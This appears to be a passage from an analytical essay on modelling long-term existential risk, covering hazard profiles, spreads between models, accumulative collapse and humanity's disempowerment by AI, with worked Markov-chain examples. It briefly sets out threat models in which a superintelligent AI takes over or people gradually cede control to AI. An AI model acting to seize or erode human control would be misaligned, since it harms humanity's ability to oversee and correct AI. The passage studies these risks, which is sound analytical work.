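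The comparison with existential hazards is weaker than it sounds, because no hazard in the simulation can cause extinction. An "existential" event causes the same collapse as running out of resources, and recovery always follows. If some of those events caused extinction, reducing them would matter more. Repeated collapses do not reduce later recoveries either. In Living with the Land, the tenth recovery would restore the same 60 units as the first. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that the parameter values come from reasoning about each scenario, not from observation, so the simulation explores what would follow from assumptions about recovery without testing them.

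### The shape of the hazard

People who agree on the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century could still disagree widely about the risk after that. The time profiles in the continuous-time model give an expected time to existential catastrophe of 194 years. If every intensity were constant and the total risk for the century were still 17.8%, the expected time would be about 509 years. Much of the gap comes from the assumption that the risk from AI rises throughout the century and then stays at its peak.

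Uncertainty about a constant risk also raises the estimated chance of long-term survival. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* considers an extinction risk that is the same in every century but unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1), or 9% for ten centuries. If the risk were known to be 50% per century, the chance of surviving ten would be only 0.1%. The risk in the first century is 50% in both cases, but each century survived is evidence that the unknown risk is low, so the estimated risk falls even though the true risk stays the same. A reader of the continuous-time essay similarly objected that Ord's estimates already include uncertainty about the underlying rates, and that treating them as known rates therefore makes risk compound too fast.

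In 2026, Sepulveda-Jimenez measured how much the estimated probability of an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years depends on the choice of model. The study compared three kinds of model: one with a temporary period of high risk (a "time of perils"), a continuous-time Markov chain with several competing risks, and a causal model in which the hazard depends on technological capability and governance. The estimates combined prior assumptions with forecasts of extinction by 2100 from a tournament on existential risk. The medians ranged from about 1% in a "post-alignment" case to about 49% in one version of the causal model.

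That range is wider than the uncertainty within any one model. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for long-term existential risk mostly reflects the modeller's assumptions about the model's structure. Part of the range may reflect different conditions, since a world that has solved AI alignment should be safer than one that has not. But the data could do little to narrow the range. Only the rate of natural catastrophes had an empirical basis, and the forecasts could not show how the chance of extinction relates to the chance of an unrecoverable collapse.

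Extrapolating from smaller disasters has a similar weakness. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal fits a line to data on terrorist attacks and extends it to an attack that kills everyone, which gives a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years. The line extends seven orders of magnitude beyond data that cover only three, and a very slight curve in it would change the result about a thousandfold.

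Cooper's full calculator, which has about 65 required parameters, has trouble with minor setbacks. It offers two rules, one exponential and one linear, for how quickly setbacks become rarer as they get larger. Cooper finds the exponential rule implausibly optimistic and the linear rule implausibly pessimistic, and says the choice between them can profoundly affect the outcome.

### Erosion before the collapse

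In most of these models, a catastrophe is a single jump from one state to another. Kasirzadeh argues that discussions of AI risk rely too heavily on this picture. In what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have withstood.

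In her example, set in 2040, AI-made disinformation has destroyed trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and networks of hacked household devices can attack power grids. A cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. None of the earlier problems was existential by itself, and a healthier society might have recovered from the blackout.

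A Markov chain can represent this process if it has states for the condition of society. Suppose society can be Sound, Strained or Fragile. In each period, it has a 5% chance of reaching security and a 10% chance of a disruption, which moves it down one step. A disruption to a Fragile society causes permanent collapse. Strained and Fragile societies also have a 10% chance of a repair, which moves them up one step.

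| Condition | Chance of security with repair | Chance of security without repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 81% | 70% |
| Strained | 72% | 56% |
| Fragile | 49% | 33% |

With repair, the same disruption lowers the chance of security by 9 percentage points in a Sound society and by 49 in a Fragile one. A model with a single ordinary state would have to give every disruption the same effect.

More states can therefore capture the accumulation, but they require more estimates. Kasirzadeh discusses economic, political and military systems that affect one another. If each of these three systems has three possible conditions, the chain has 27 states and up to 729 transition probabilities. Ten systems would give 59,049 states. She calls for simulations of the feedback between such systems, and acknowledges that researchers still have to validate the simulations and find early warning signs.

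Accumulated losses are also a problem for definitions of existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's view that such a catastrophe is "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Suppose ten separate setbacks each permanently remove a fifth of the remaining value of the future. Together they remove 89% of it, but no single setback comes near a threshold of 50%, so checking each event separately would never reveal an existential catastrophe. One could still apply Greaves's inequality to the whole sequence as a single event. The question does not arise in a Markov chain, because each state has a value regardless of the events that led to it.

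### Loss without a collapse

Humanity might also lose its prospects without any collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse that leaves civilisation unable to recover, and a loss of human influence over the future. People could hand over decisions to AI so gradually that the last of these happens while they are alive and prosperous. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore divide the probability of an existential outcome E into two parts:

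P(E) = p_cat (1 − Q_cat) + P(E without a catastrophe)

Here p_cat is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q_cat is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if such a catastrophe happens. If p_cat is 10%, Q_cat is 70% and the last term is 2%, the total is 5%. A model that included only catastrophes would give 3%.

The formula is an identity, so it cannot show how likely either route is. It does help in judging safety measures, because it shows that a measure can lower Q_cat, the share of catastrophes that are recoverable, and still make permanent catastrophe less likely. Suppose that, out of 100 possible futures, ten contain a catastrophe and three of those catastrophes are permanent. A new safeguard prevents five of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the permanent ones. Q_cat falls from 70% (seven of ten) to 50% (two of four), so resilience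 appears to have declined, but the number of futures with a permanent catastrophe has fallen from three to two.

A Markov chain can represent the second route with an absorbing state, Disempowered, that humanity can enter directly from the dangerous period. In the earlier example, if the chance of reaching security in each attempt falls from 60% to 55% and the chance of entering Disempowered is 5%, the chance of ever reaching security drops from 79% to 72%.

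Cooper's models could count a future as a success even if an oppressive regime, or an AI that had disempowered humanity, was what spread to other stars, because the calculators leave the welfare of an interstellar civilisation to a separate judgement. Cooper lists long-lasting totalitarian governments among the developments that could make the picture very different. To separate good interstellar futures from bad ones, a modeller needs at least two secure states with different values.

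The modeller also has to decide whether disempowerment is really absorbing. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Suppose a disempowered humanity has a 1% chance of regaining control each century and a 0.1% chance of extinction. After 1,000 years, it has a 90% chance of still being disempowered, so a simulation of that length would make the state look almost permanent. Yet humanity has a 91% chance of eventually regaining control. Judged only by this absorption probability, disempowerment looks only slightly worse than freedom, even though leaving it takes about 9,000 years on average. To count those years as a loss, the modeller has to give each state a reward per period and choose a horizon or a discount factor.
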